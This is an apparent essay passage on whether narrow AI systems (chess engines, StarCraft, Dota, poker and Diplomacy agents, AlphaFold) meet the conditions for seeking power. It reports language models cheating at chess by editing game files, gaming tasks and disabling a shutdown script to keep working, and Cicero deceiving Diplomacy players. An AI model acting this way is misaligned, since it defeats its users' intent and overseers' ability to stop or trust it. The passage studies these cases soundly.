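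The 3/4 is therefore not an estimate of how likely a real system is to resist shutdown. His objections are much weaker against the case without "off", which involves no counting. If "off" is missing, no reward function can produce a planned preference for staying on, however carefully its designer chose it. So the mathematics supports only the claim that a planner needs some representation of shutdown before it can resist for Omohundro's reasons, but a planner with that representation may still not resist.

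### Language models against Stockfish

A chess player that can do more than choose moves may cheat, as an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, showed in early 2025. The group told language models to win as Black against Stockfish and let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game. Some altered the game's files or used Stockfish itself to choose their moves (Chris Morris, *Sore loser*, 2025).

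Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* reports that in hundreds of tests between January 10 and February 13, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 percent of its games and DeepSeek R1 in 11 percent. These figures include failed attempts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers told them that normal play would fail. In later tests, OpenAI's o3 also often tampered without that hint.

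This is an example of specification gaming, in which a system scores well on the task as its users set it by doing something they didn't intend. Omohundro had described a similar possibility in his 2008 talk, where a chess robot whose goal is to maximize its internal count of wins could change the count instead of playing chess.

Critics objected that the instruction was ambiguous. The researchers told the models to "win" against a powerful engine, not to play a fair game, and a person with the same instruction and access might also wonder whether they were meant to play ordinary chess. Defenders replied that specification gaming always involves instructions that are open to interpretation. The critics have a good case against calling the models dishonest, but the ambiguity matters less for the comparison with engines, because Stockfish was playing to win the same game and no wording could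 have led it to edit a file.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) point out in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that the models in the experiment are now old and that chess is a single toy setting. They built eight more varied tests, and every leading model they tried gamed the task at least some of the time in most of them. They also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the rate of gaming was 32 to 170 percent higher afterward.

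One of the eight tests is close to Omohundro's subject. In it, a model sorts a user's email, and a colleague writes to suggest replacing the model with a better assistant. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured whether the model told the user to ignore this message more often than a similar one about replacing a different assistant. However, other tests produced the highest average rates of gaming, such as one in which a model could reach its sales quota only by recording an invalid sale.

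Palisade has also tested shutdown directly, and found that some language models disabled a shutdown script so that they could keep working. Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined the same set-up and reduced the rate to zero by telling the model that the shutdown instruction took precedence over all others. When Palisade tried that wording on other models, some still disabled the script. Both groups think the models were mostly trying to finish their task, and neither attributes the behaviour to a general urge to survive. This is fairly close to Omohundro's reasoning, in which staying on matters only because the work isn't done.

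### Which prerequisites an engine meets

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith sets out the prerequisites for an AI "going rogue", by which he means seeking power in harmful and unintended ways. He thinks that he and others had been too vague about instrumental convergence, since it isn't enough to show that an AI system has *some* incentive to seek power. His prerequisites concern the system's agency, motivation and incentives. A chess engine compares with these prerequisites as follows.

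| Kind | Prerequisite | Does a chess engine meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | It can search over plans and choose among them | Yes, for chess moves |
| Agency | Planning drives what it actually does | Yes |
| Agency | It follows through on its plans | Yes; it searches again on every turn, but for the same goal |
| Agency | The plans it considers include going rogue | No |
| Motivation | It aims at outcomes in the world | Only at the result on the board |
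| Motivation | It looks far enough ahead to gain power and then use it | No; nothing after the game counts |
| Incentive | Going rogue looks better overall than its best alternative | The comparison can't arise |

The incentive condition depends on how satisfied the system is with its best ordinary option, how much it values the power it could gain, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how bad it would be to try and fail. Suppose a chess robot did understand its off switch. Staff turn it off every night, and it expects to play 1,000 more games if it lets them. If it disables the switch, it will play 2,000, but if they catch it trying, they will scrap it and it will play none. Even with no scruples, a robot that maximises its expected number of games should resist only if its chance of success is above one half.

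Omohundro's version leaves out the possibility of failure, which makes resistance look more automatic than it is. This matters less for an extremely capable system, because if the robot were almost certain to succeed, even a small gain in games would be enough reason to resist. Carlsmith thinks this is why the classic arguments, which imagine an AI that can take over the world very easily, did not need to examine incentives in detail.

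He also warns against relying on a capable system to overlook a rogue plan it would otherwise choose, because safety would then depend on the system continuing to make mistakes. Chess engines such as Stockfish don't carry that risk, because protecting their power supply isn't a chess move they could overlook.

Engineers could supply some of the missing prerequisites without making an engine more likely to resist. For example, they could extend its planning horizon by having it maximise its score over a whole season of tournaments. If its model included the schedule, it might then accept a quick draw in one game to save computing time for the next. It still couldn't plan to protect its power supply unless the engineers also included the power supply in the model.

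## Agents for video games, poker and Diplomacy

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers built strong agents for StarCraft II, Dota 2, poker and Diplomacy, though not all of the agents were superhuman. These games require skills that look much more like the strategy and persuasion on Carlsmith's list of power-granting tasks than chess and Go skills do. Chess and Go players take turns on a board that both can see. StarCraft II and Dota 2 players act continuously and can't see most of what their opponents are doing. Poker players hide their cards and bluff, and Diplomacy players negotiate in private and often break their word.

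### AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. A player who loses every building loses the game. DeepMind's AlphaStar receives an overview map and a list of the units it can see, but has to move a virtual camera to get full details. At each step it has about 10^26 possible actions. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al.) describes limiting AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds so that it couldn't win through speed alone.

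AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 percent. Imitation alone put it above 84 percent of ranked players. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for winning, and sometimes also for following strategies from human games. The human data was essential. In a simplified test, training without it lowered the agent's rating from 1,540 to 149, on a scale where a player that does nothing scores 0.

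Plain self-play works poorly in StarCraft because strategies can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. An agent that trains only against its latest version may go round the cycle without improving. Vinyals and colleagues therefore set up a league of past and present agents, including "exploiters" whose only job was to find weaknesses in the others. In about half of its games, a main agent met past members of the league, with a probability proportional to:

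(1 − w)^k

Here w is the agent's win rate against that opponent, and k is a positive constant. If k is 2, the agent is matched with an opponent it beats half the time 25 times as often as with one it beats 90 percent of the time, and never with one it always beats. The league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 players.

During play, AlphaStar's network keeps a memory of the game so far and outputs each action directly, without the kind of search AlphaZero does. DeepMind (2019) announced that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races, above 99.8 percent of active players. About 90,000 people had a rank on the European server where it played, so roughly 180 of them may have been better. AlphaStar therefore reached a very high human rank but was not superhuman. It played anonymously, and Vinyals and colleagues did not test whether people could learn to beat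 it by playing it repeatedly.

### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. Each player controls one hero, collects gold to make it stronger, and helps attack the other team's base. OpenAI Five controls each of its five heroes with a copy of the same neural network. It acts about seven times a second, or roughly 20,000 steps in a 45-minute game, compared with about 80 moves in chess. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave it some 16,000 values at each step to describe what a human player could see. This was a slight advantage, because a person has to click around the map to find the same information.

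The network learned through self-play, playing 80 percent of its games against its current version and the rest against older ones. Training took ten months, during which the developers modified the network more than twenty times to keep up with changes to the game and to their own code. They rewarded it for winning and for intermediate results such as collecting resources, so it didn't have to learn on its own that resources were useful. They then subtracted whatever reward the opposing team earned. Like AlphaStar, the network picks actions without search.

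In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games, including 3,140 that people abandoned. Without those abandoned games, its win rate was 99.0 percent. OpenAI Five was superhuman on average, but at a reduced version of Dota 2. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, the developers removed a few items, and handwritten scripts bought its equipment.

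Twenty-nine teams beat the Dota 2 agent during those four days, winning 42 games in total. A few months later, Brown and Sandholm (2019) noted that people had learned with experience to beat both this agent and an early version of AlphaStar. KataGo later proved to have a similar weakness.

### Pluribus

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Pluribus to play six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker. Each player gets two private cards and bets over four rounds as shared cards appear on the table. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise. Pluribus takes its own cards, the shared cards and the betting as input. It has no information about who its opponents are and never adjusts to their habits.

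Earlier poker programs played against one opponent and aimed for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, this means choosing each option a third of the time. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows such a strategy can't lose on average. That guarantee doesn't hold with six players, so Brown and Sandholm aimed instead to beat strong professionals consistently.

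Pluribus first computes a strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint, by playing against copies of itself, starting with random moves. After each practice hand, it reviews one player's decisions and uses the copies' strategies to calculate how much better or worse each alternative would have done. It adds these differences to a running total for each action, called regret, and then chooses actions with higher regret more often.

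Suppose a player calls and loses $100, when folding would have cost nothing and raising would have won $50. The program adds $100 to its regret total for folding and $150 to its total for raising. If those were the only totals and the program chose in proportion to them, it would next raise 60 percent of the time and fold 40 percent. The earliest hands are poor evidence because every copy of the program was still playing randomly. Pluribus therefore at first gives the Tth round of practice a weight of T. After 100 rounds, the first round makes up 1/5,050 of the total weight, instead of the 1/100 it would have if all rounds counted equally.

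To keep the calculation manageable, Pluribus considers at most 14 bet sizes and groups similar hands. Computing the blueprint took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 on rented computers.

The blueprint is too coarse for most of a real hand, so after the first betting round Pluribus usually searches for a better strategy. It can't search as a chess engine does, because the value of a poker situation depends on what the other players believe. The same problem arises in a game of rock-paper-scissors where one player secretly commits first. If her search assumes that the opponent will choose at random, all three options look equally good, so she may always play rock. An opponent who noticed would always play paper.

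Pluribus avoids this by assuming that every player can change strategy at the point where its search stops. Each can continue with the blueprint, or with a version that folds, calls or raises more often. A lopsided plan does badly against at least one of these, so the search favours balanced ones. Pluribus also calculates how it would play every hand it could hold before it acts on the one it has. If it bet only with strong hands, its opponents would fold whenever it bet, so the calculation leads it to bluff with some weak hands too, without reading faces or moods.

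Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus against 13 professionals, playing five at a time, each of whom had won more than $1 million. Over 10,000 hands, Pluribus won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.025 even after a statistical correction for luck. The big blind is a compulsory opening bet, so if it were $100, Pluribus would have won an average of $4.80 a hand. In a second test, two professionals separately played 5,000 hands each against five copies of Pluribus and lost overall, though one lost by too little to rule out chance. Sandholm called the performance superhuman, according to Carnegie Mellon University. He is probably right, but there is much less evidence for this than there is for chess engines.

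### Cicero

Diplomacy has seven players, each controlling a European power just before the First World War. Before each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, and their promises aren't binding. Everyone then reveals their moves at once. A player wins by holding a majority of the territories called supply centres.

Meta's Cicero sees the board, the moves so far and its own conversations. It combines a planning module, which decides what to do, with a language model, which writes the messages. The planning module starts with a model of what people tend to do in a given position after a given conversation. It adjusts these predictions on the assumption that players also want to do well. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, give the main step of this calculation, in which the new probability of an action is proportional to:

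τ × e^(Q/λ)

Here τ is the action's probability in the model of human play, Q is its expected value to the player, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows human habits. Suppose people choose move A 80 percent of the time and move B 20 percent, but A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.4. The predicted probability of B is about 23 percent when λ is 1 and about 65 percent when λ is 0.1. Cicero repeats this calculation until it has a forecast for every player, then picks the move that does best against the forecast.

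Cicero gives its language model "intents", which are the moves planned for itself and for the player it is talking to. Developers trained this model on about 40,000 human games with nearly 13 million messages, so that it would write what a person with those intents might write. Filters then discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intents, or would hurt Cicero's prospects by giving away too much. Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and finally plays the latest plan.

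In 2022, Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy against 82 people who did not know it was an AI. It scored 25.8 percent on average, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game.

A later test suggests that Cicero may be superhuman at the moves themselves. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, and Cicero won 20. The copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had had an equal chance. They still beat the people, who included some top players, by a large margin.

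### The dispute over deception

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it would be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They based its messages on the moves it planned to make that turn, and they trained the intent-labeling model on conversations that looked truthful. Meta's website presents honesty as one of Cicero's tactics.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined the game transcripts and called Cicero "an expert liar". In their main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In other cases, it agreed to a demilitarised zone with England but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England, and it broke a non-aggression agreement with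 Russia. After its computers went down for ten minutes, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. According to an AFP report in the Taipei Times (2024), Meta did not contest the claims about deception but described Cicero as "purely a research project".

Cicero's design readily explains its broken promises. An honest statement of its plan becomes false if the plan changes, and Cicero gives little weight to consistency when it picks its final move. It chooses the move that maximizes expected value + λ × log τ, where τ is the move's probability in a model of human play and λ is only 0.003. Even if a promise makes the promised move 99 times as likely as a betrayal in that model, Cicero still chooses the betrayal if it adds more than about 0.014 to the expected value. That is 1.4 percentage points if value means the expected share of the final score.

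The North Sea example is harder to interpret. Park and colleagues call it premeditated because Cicero made its agreement with Germany before its promise to England. But Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves and didn't model how dialogue affected longer relationships, so it probably had no plan to build up a false alliance. They also acknowledge that some messages contradicted Cicero's plans, and in one test the filter for such messages caught only 65 percent of them. The promise to England may have come from a language model trained on many human promises of this kind.

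Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not the system has beliefs or intentions of its own. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also classifies Cicero by its effects, and argues that deception emerged because players who reveal hostile plans in Diplomacy are at a disadvantage. Cicero clearly deceived people by these definitions, but the evidence that it planned its deception several turns ahead is much weaker.

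Cicero also wasn't unusually deceptive by the standards of the game. Wongkamjan and colleagues compared players' messages with their later moves and found broken commitments in 0.76 percent of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5 percent of people's messages to each other. These figures are rough because only about half of the cases their detector flagged were real, and it missed broken alliances when the messages didn't mention specific moves. When Cicero suggested a move that a human player hadn't already planned, it persuaded the player 10.9 percent of the time, while people persuaded each other 21.1 percent of the time. Yet the human players, who knew that some opponents were bots, suspected that 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with only 7.1 percent of other people's.

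Cicero's conversation may have had little effect on its results. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, players using the best form of communication gained about 0.2 more supply centres than those sending random messages, while those playing France gained 2.8 more than those playing Russia. Jonathan May, who worked on the study, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero is good because it knows what moves to make, and that it "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

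### Whether long play proves planning

Dota 2 requires early decisions whose benefits come half an hour later, which may suggest that a winning agent plans. Carlsmith says that AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, carries out complex, flexible strategies over long periods, but he leaves open whether it does anything close enough to representing the long-term consequences of its actions and choosing on that basis.

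AlphaStar's training gives some reason for doubt. AlphaStar copied people's opening moves from hundreds of thousands of games, and reinforcement learning then strengthened whatever tended to win. An agent trained this way might put up a building early because winners usually do, without predicting the battle in which it will matter. Park and colleagues report that AlphaStar learned to feint, sending troops somewhere as a distraction, but a habit of sending troops there in such situations would look the same from outside as a calculated diversion. AlphaStar had a component that predicted who would win, but used it only during training.

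The lack of an explicit search also doesn't settle whether AlphaStar plans. Carlsmith points out that all complex thinking consists of simpler steps, so behaviour made of rules of thumb isn't necessarily different from human planning. Leela's chess network seems to look ahead even without its search, and AlphaStar's network might too. One useful test would be to change the result of a familiar action. A planner that knew about the change should adjust immediately, while a habit would persist until further training removed it.

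An agent can also plan explicitly over only a short period. Pluribus searches ahead, but it plays a poker hand in about 20 seconds. Cicero's Diplomacy games last up to two hours, but its planning module considers only the current turn and uses a learned estimate for everything after it.

### Agents that play many games

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five each play one game. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), Danijar Hafner and colleagues presented DreamerV3, a more general approach that learns a world model from experience and then practises on sequences of events that the model generates. With the same settings it performed well on more than 150 tasks, and it learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. Each task still needed a newly trained agent, so DreamerV3, like AlphaZero, is a general method that produces narrow players. It also complicates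 the question of planning, because it uses its world model heavily in training but chooses its actions without looking ahead when it plays.

DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, can play games it has never trained on. It sees the screen, uses a virtual keyboard and mouse, and follows instructions in ordinary language. DeepMind tested SIMA 2 on two games held out of training, the Viking survival game ASKA and MineDojo, a research version of Minecraft. It completed more tasks in them than its predecessor did, but still struggled with very long ones. SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, a general model, so it isn't a narrow system. Following instructions in an unfamiliar game is also much easier than beating the game's best players.

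### The four questions for game agents

The table covers the questions about automation, planning and world models for the four main agents.

| Agent | Does it automate the whole game? | Does it explicitly look ahead while playing? | What does it take into account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | Yes | No | The map and the units it can see |
| OpenAI Five | Mostly; scripts handle purchases | No | Heroes, buildings and other visible features of the game |
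| Pluribus | Yes | Yes, usually after the first betting round | Cards, bets and ways that opponents might continue |
| Cicero | Yes | Yes, for the current turn | The board, its conversations and other players' likely moves |

Winning at most of these games grants little power, but poker is a partial exception because people play it for money. Brown and Sandholm withheld Pluribus's code for this reason. A program that made $4.80 a hand would earn $480 an hour at 100 hands an hour, but only if five professionals kept playing against it at a loss. The methods might be worth more than the program. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* reported that two of Sandholm's companies might use them in services for business and military clients. Pluribus itself could not do that work because it can only fold, call or raise.

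Cicero's task is closer to the ones on Carlsmith's list, but Cicero is less persuasive than humans, and its planning module can only choose moves on the Diplomacy board. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* argues that Cicero's method of generating messages could work in other text conversations, but that the program itself would need substantial rebuilding.

An important difference between Cicero and a chess engine is that Cicero's world model includes people. It predicts what each player will do and how a conversation might change that. However, it represents people only as players who move armies and fleets, and does not represent the people who run it or the computers it runs on. When those computers failed for ten minutes, Cicero was in effect switched off. The excuse about a girlfriend was something a human player might have typed, but Cicero's planning could not have represented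 the real reason for its absence.

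## Protein structure predictors

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is a narrow AI system that only predicts the shapes of proteins, a problem that matters for medicine and much of basic biology. Two of its creators won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Because scientific research is on Carlsmith's list of power-granting tasks, AlphaFold is a better test case than any game for the claim that superhuman skill in a power-granting field makes a system dangerous.

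### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. Each link in the chain is called a residue, and a typical protein has several hundred. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does because it controls which other molecules fit against it. Most drugs work by binding to a protein. Some HIV drugs, for example, bind in a pocket of an enzyme that the virus needs to replicate.

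Biologists can read a protein's sequence cheaply from DNA, but finding its shape is much harder. A laboratory has to produce and purify the protein. In the most established method, it then grows a crystal of the protein and records how the crystal scatters X-rays. Mohnen and Gans (2026) estimate in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* that one structure costs about $100,000 to $300,000 and takes months to years. After decades of such work, experiments covered only 17 percent of the residues in human proteins (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*).

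A computer can't find a protein's structure by trying every possible shape. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) cites a 1969 estimate that a small protein of 100 residues has about 10^47 possible shapes. Checking them all at 10^13 shapes a second would take 10^34 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, gets around this problem mainly by using evidence from evolution. Given a sequence, it searches databases for related ones, usually versions of the same protein in other organisms. It lines them up in a table with a row for each sequence and a column for each residue.

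*An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* notes that residues that touch tend to mutate together, so the table contains hints about the protein's shape. Suppose residue 20 has a positive charge, residue 75 has a negative one, and their attraction helps hold the protein together. A mutation that makes residue 20 negative will weaken the protein unless residue 75 becomes positive. If the two residues change together across hundreds of species, they are probably close in the folded protein, even though they are 55 places apart in the chain.

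AlphaFold 2 also keeps a second table, with an entry for every pair of residues. For a protein with 300 residues, this table has 90,000 entries, each a list of numbers describing how the two residues relate. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how 48 successive blocks of the network refine both tables. Each block uses patterns across the related sequences to update the pair table, which then influences how the network processes the sequences.

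The pair table also has to describe a structure that can exist in three dimensions. If residues A and B are 5 units apart, and B and C are 6 apart, then A and C can't be more than 11 apart. The network therefore updates each pair's entry using the entries that link both residues to a third, for every possible third residue. Jumper and colleagues built this operation into the network, but training determines how the network uses it.

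A second part of the network, the structure module, converts the tables into coordinates. It treats each residue as a separate piece with its own position and orientation, starts them all at the same point, and then moves and rotates them over several rounds. The chain can break during this process, which lets the network correct one region without moving the rest of the protein. AlphaFold 2 feeds the result back through the whole network several times before producing its final prediction.

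The network also gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well the distances around that residue would match an experimental structure. A score above 90 suggests very close agreement, while a score above 70 suggests that the backbone is right but some side groups may be out of place. In a test on 10,795 protein chains, the correlation between a chain's average confidence and its actual accuracy was 0.76.

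AlphaFold 2 was trained to predict protein structures that laboratories had already determined, and training reduced the distance between the predicted and measured positions of atoms. Unlike AlphaZero, it had no opponent and no reward for the results of a series of actions. Jumper and colleagues then used a trained network to predict about 350,000 more structures and added the most confident predictions to the training data for a new network, which was considerably more accurate than the first.

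### AlphaFold 3 and newer systems

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024) introduced a version of AlphaFold that predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and possible drugs. It relies less on related sequences than its predecessor and replaces the structure module with a diffusion model, which starts from randomly placed atoms and removes the randomness step by step. Because this method treats all atoms the same way, AlphaFold 3 could train on nearly all known structures, not just those of proteins.

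The research organisation Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2, a protein structure predictor built on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. The hypothesis is that a network that learns the patterns in enough sequences will also learn the rules of folding.

Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that DeepMind launched, announced its Drug Design Engine in February 2026. On the test cases least like the training data, the system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how a small molecule sits in a protein. It also predicts how strongly the molecule binds, which a structure alone doesn't show.

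### Results in blind tests

The main test of structure predictors is a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), held every two years since 1994. Laboratories provide sequences of proteins whose structures they have determined but not published, or will soon determine. Contestants submit predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental results. Contestants can't look up the answers, so CASP is much better evidence than a test on published structures.

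One common measure of error is the root-mean-square deviation. After the assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one as closely as possible, they measure the distance d between the two positions of each of the N residues and calculate:

√((d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / N)

Squaring gives large errors extra weight. Four residues with errors of 1, 1, 1 and 3 have a deviation of √3, or about 1.7, although their average error is 1.5. In the 2020 contest, CASP14, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, excluding the worst-fitting 5 percent of residues, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

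CASP also uses GDT_TS, a score that is less sensitive to a few badly placed residues. It averages the percentages of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. Assessors had long treated a score of 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy. Hill and Stein write that winning teams rarely averaged above 40 until 2016, that the first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and that AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90.

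Progress on single proteins has since levelled off, mostly because little room for improvement remains. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) found a small gain in 2022 and almost none in 2024. They think most predictions now agree with experiment as closely as experimental error allows. The exceptions are mainly large proteins. In 2024, 21 of the 54 test units had no prediction that scored 90 or more, and only three of those 21 came from proteins with fewer than 500 residues.

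Other problems are much further from a solution. Predictions of how several proteins fit together improved greatly in 2022, but are probably still less accurate than experiments. For RNA, neural networks did no better than older methods in 2024, and both did badly without a similar known structure to work from. Predictions of the different shapes one protein can take were also poor. Contestants also ranked drug-like molecules badly by how strongly they bind, and having the experimental structures didn't help.

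The 2026 contest concentrated on these weak areas (CASP, *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques*, 2026). Mao and Yang reported on November 30 that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin had come first in several categories (*我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, 2026). The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best of the resulting structures. A ranking doesn't show how much the field as a whole has improved.

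Randolph reported in August 2026, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that DeepMind had dissolved the group, though the AlphaFold database and prediction server remain available. John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction. He still thinks it did what DeepMind set out to do, but he lists how proteins change shape and bind other molecules among the remaining problems.

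### What "superhuman" means for a structure predictor

Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold as superhuman, but nobody works out the positions of thousands of atoms from an amino acid sequence unaided, so beating every human at that would mean very little. It is more useful to compare AlphaFold with experts who use software and with laboratories that run experiments.

For much of CASP's history, methods that included human judgement did better than fully automatic ones. But in 2024 an automatic server produced the best results on single proteins, so human experts no longer seem to add much to the best programs on this part of the task, at least in the contest.

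Comparing predictors with laboratories is harder, because CASP treats the experimental structure as the right answer. A prediction that was more accurate than the experiment would lose points. This can matter in practice, since in 2024 an assessor used predictions to suggest possible corrections to three experimental structures. In general, AlphaFold matches good experiments on many single proteins but does worse on harder problems.

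AlphaFold's clear advantage is speed and scale. It produces a structure in minutes or hours, and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offers more than 260 million free predictions, about 2,000 times the number of distinct proteins whose structures laboratories have determined and made public. That output can fairly be called superhuman, but in the sense that a telescope is better than the naked eye. It is weaker evidence of how the system would fare against people than a chess engine's record is.

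### Whether the models have learned physics

A program could predict protein structures accurately because it has learned how atoms attract and repel each other, or because it recognises patterns in known proteins. These explanations lead to different expectations about how it would perform on proteins that evolution never produced. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested which explanation fits AlphaFold 3 and three similar models by disrupting the sites where small molecules bind.

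Masters and colleagues' main example was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Eleven residues touch the ATP. They changed all eleven in three different ways, used each model to predict where the ATP would go, and ran physical simulations to check whether it would stay in place.

| Change to the eleven residues | Probability that ATP stays bound, by simulation | What the four models predicted |
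|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | ATP in or near its usual position |
| Replaced with glycine, the smallest amino acid | 42% | Almost the same position in all four |
| Replaced with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket | 0% | Two left ATP entirely in the pocket; the others moved it but kept it close |
| Replaced with amino acids of very different size and polarity | 0% | ATP still in the pocket in all four |

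The glycine result is weaker evidence than it looks, because in the simulation ATP often stayed bound through its contacts with the protein's backbone. The other two changes are much stronger evidence against the idea that the models follow physics. Some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

All four models had trained on the CDK2 structure, so they might have memorised it. But three of them also kept a molecule in place in MEK1, an enzyme whose test structure was not in their training data. Masters and colleagues then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. Among its confident predictions, 78 percent were correct for the unmodified proteins. After they wrecked the binding sites, 42 to 52 percent still put the molecule in its original position. AlphaFold 3 therefore responded to the damage in many cases, but far fewer than it should have.

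Changing the small molecule instead of the protein gave mixed results. In one test, Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose, which blocks the bonds that hold it in its enzyme. In simulations, glucose stayed bound 81 percent of the time with one methyl group, 6 percent with two and never with three. The model Chai-1 moved glucose out after the first addition, which was too early, while Boltz-1 still had it close to the original site after the fifth. AlphaFold 3 moved it out gradually, which was the right trend, but none of the three models matched the simulations closely.

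Masters and colleagues attribute the failures on altered proteins to the search for related sequences and structures. Changing eleven residues hardly affects the search results, so the models receive much the same evidence as before and make much the same prediction. Like KataGo in Go, the models are excellent on ordinary inputs but fail on inputs designed to be unusual.

The models are still useful in practice, and copying can't explain all of their success. Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold 2 was often accurate even when no similar structure was known. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* describes earlier prospective tests in which researchers used either AlphaFold 2's predictions or experimental structures to search for new molecules that bind to a protein. They found similar numbers of molecules, of similar quality, with each.

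AlphaFold 3's record with small molecules is also strong, but harder to interpret. On a standard test it placed 80.5 percent of them within 2 ångströms of the right position, though *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* raises the concern that such tests overlap with the training data. In CASP's 2024 round it beat every contestant at placing small molecules, with a median error of just over 1 ångström. Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider that about good enough for a chemist deciding what to make next, but roughly half of the predictions missed this standard, and the proteins in that round were well-known drug targets.

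These findings are consistent with each other if the models have learned mostly from the evolutionary record of which proteins work. Because that record reflects physics, it is a good guide to natural proteins, which are what biologists usually ask about, but it is less useful for predicting the effect of rebuilding a binding site from scratch. Isomorphic Labs' better results on unfamiliar molecules suggest that newer systems generalise further, but the benchmark uses real complexes rather than deliberately disrupted ones.

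### One drug project from target to trial

Hill and Stein use saquinavir, the first drug of its kind against HIV, to show where protein structures enter drug development. The project predates AlphaFold, and laboratories determined the protein's structure by experiment. The last column shows where a predictor could help in a similar project today.

| Step | What happened with saquinavir | Use of a structure predictor |
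|---|---|---|
| Find and validate a target | Researchers showed that HIV can't produce infectious particles without its protease enzyme, and published the enzyme's structure in 1989 | Could supply the structure and suggest how the protein works |
| Find and improve a molecule | Chemists designed molecules to fit the enzyme's binding site | Main use: could help screen molecules by computer and show where to modify them |
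| Test for safety before human trials | In a typical project, researchers study how animals absorb and break down the drug, and whether it is toxic | Little direct use |
| Run clinical trials | Trials of this class of drugs showed dramatic falls in the amount of virus in patients, and regulators approved saquinavir in 1995 | Little direct use |

Even in the first two steps, people have most of the work to do. They have to establish that blocking the protein would help patients, and then make the candidate molecules and test whether they bind. A correct structure can't show that a drug is safe or that a disease depends on the protein.

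Drug development usually takes 10 to 15 years, though the urgency of AIDS cut this to about six for saquinavir. If a project takes 12 years and determining a structure takes one of them, a perfect and instant predictor shortens the project by at most a twelfth, or about 8 percent. This rough estimate leaves out the possible gain from choosing better molecules, which could matter more because it might prevent expensive failures later. Isomorphic Labs itself says that understanding structures was not enough to move real drug projects onto a computer.

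### Measured effects on research

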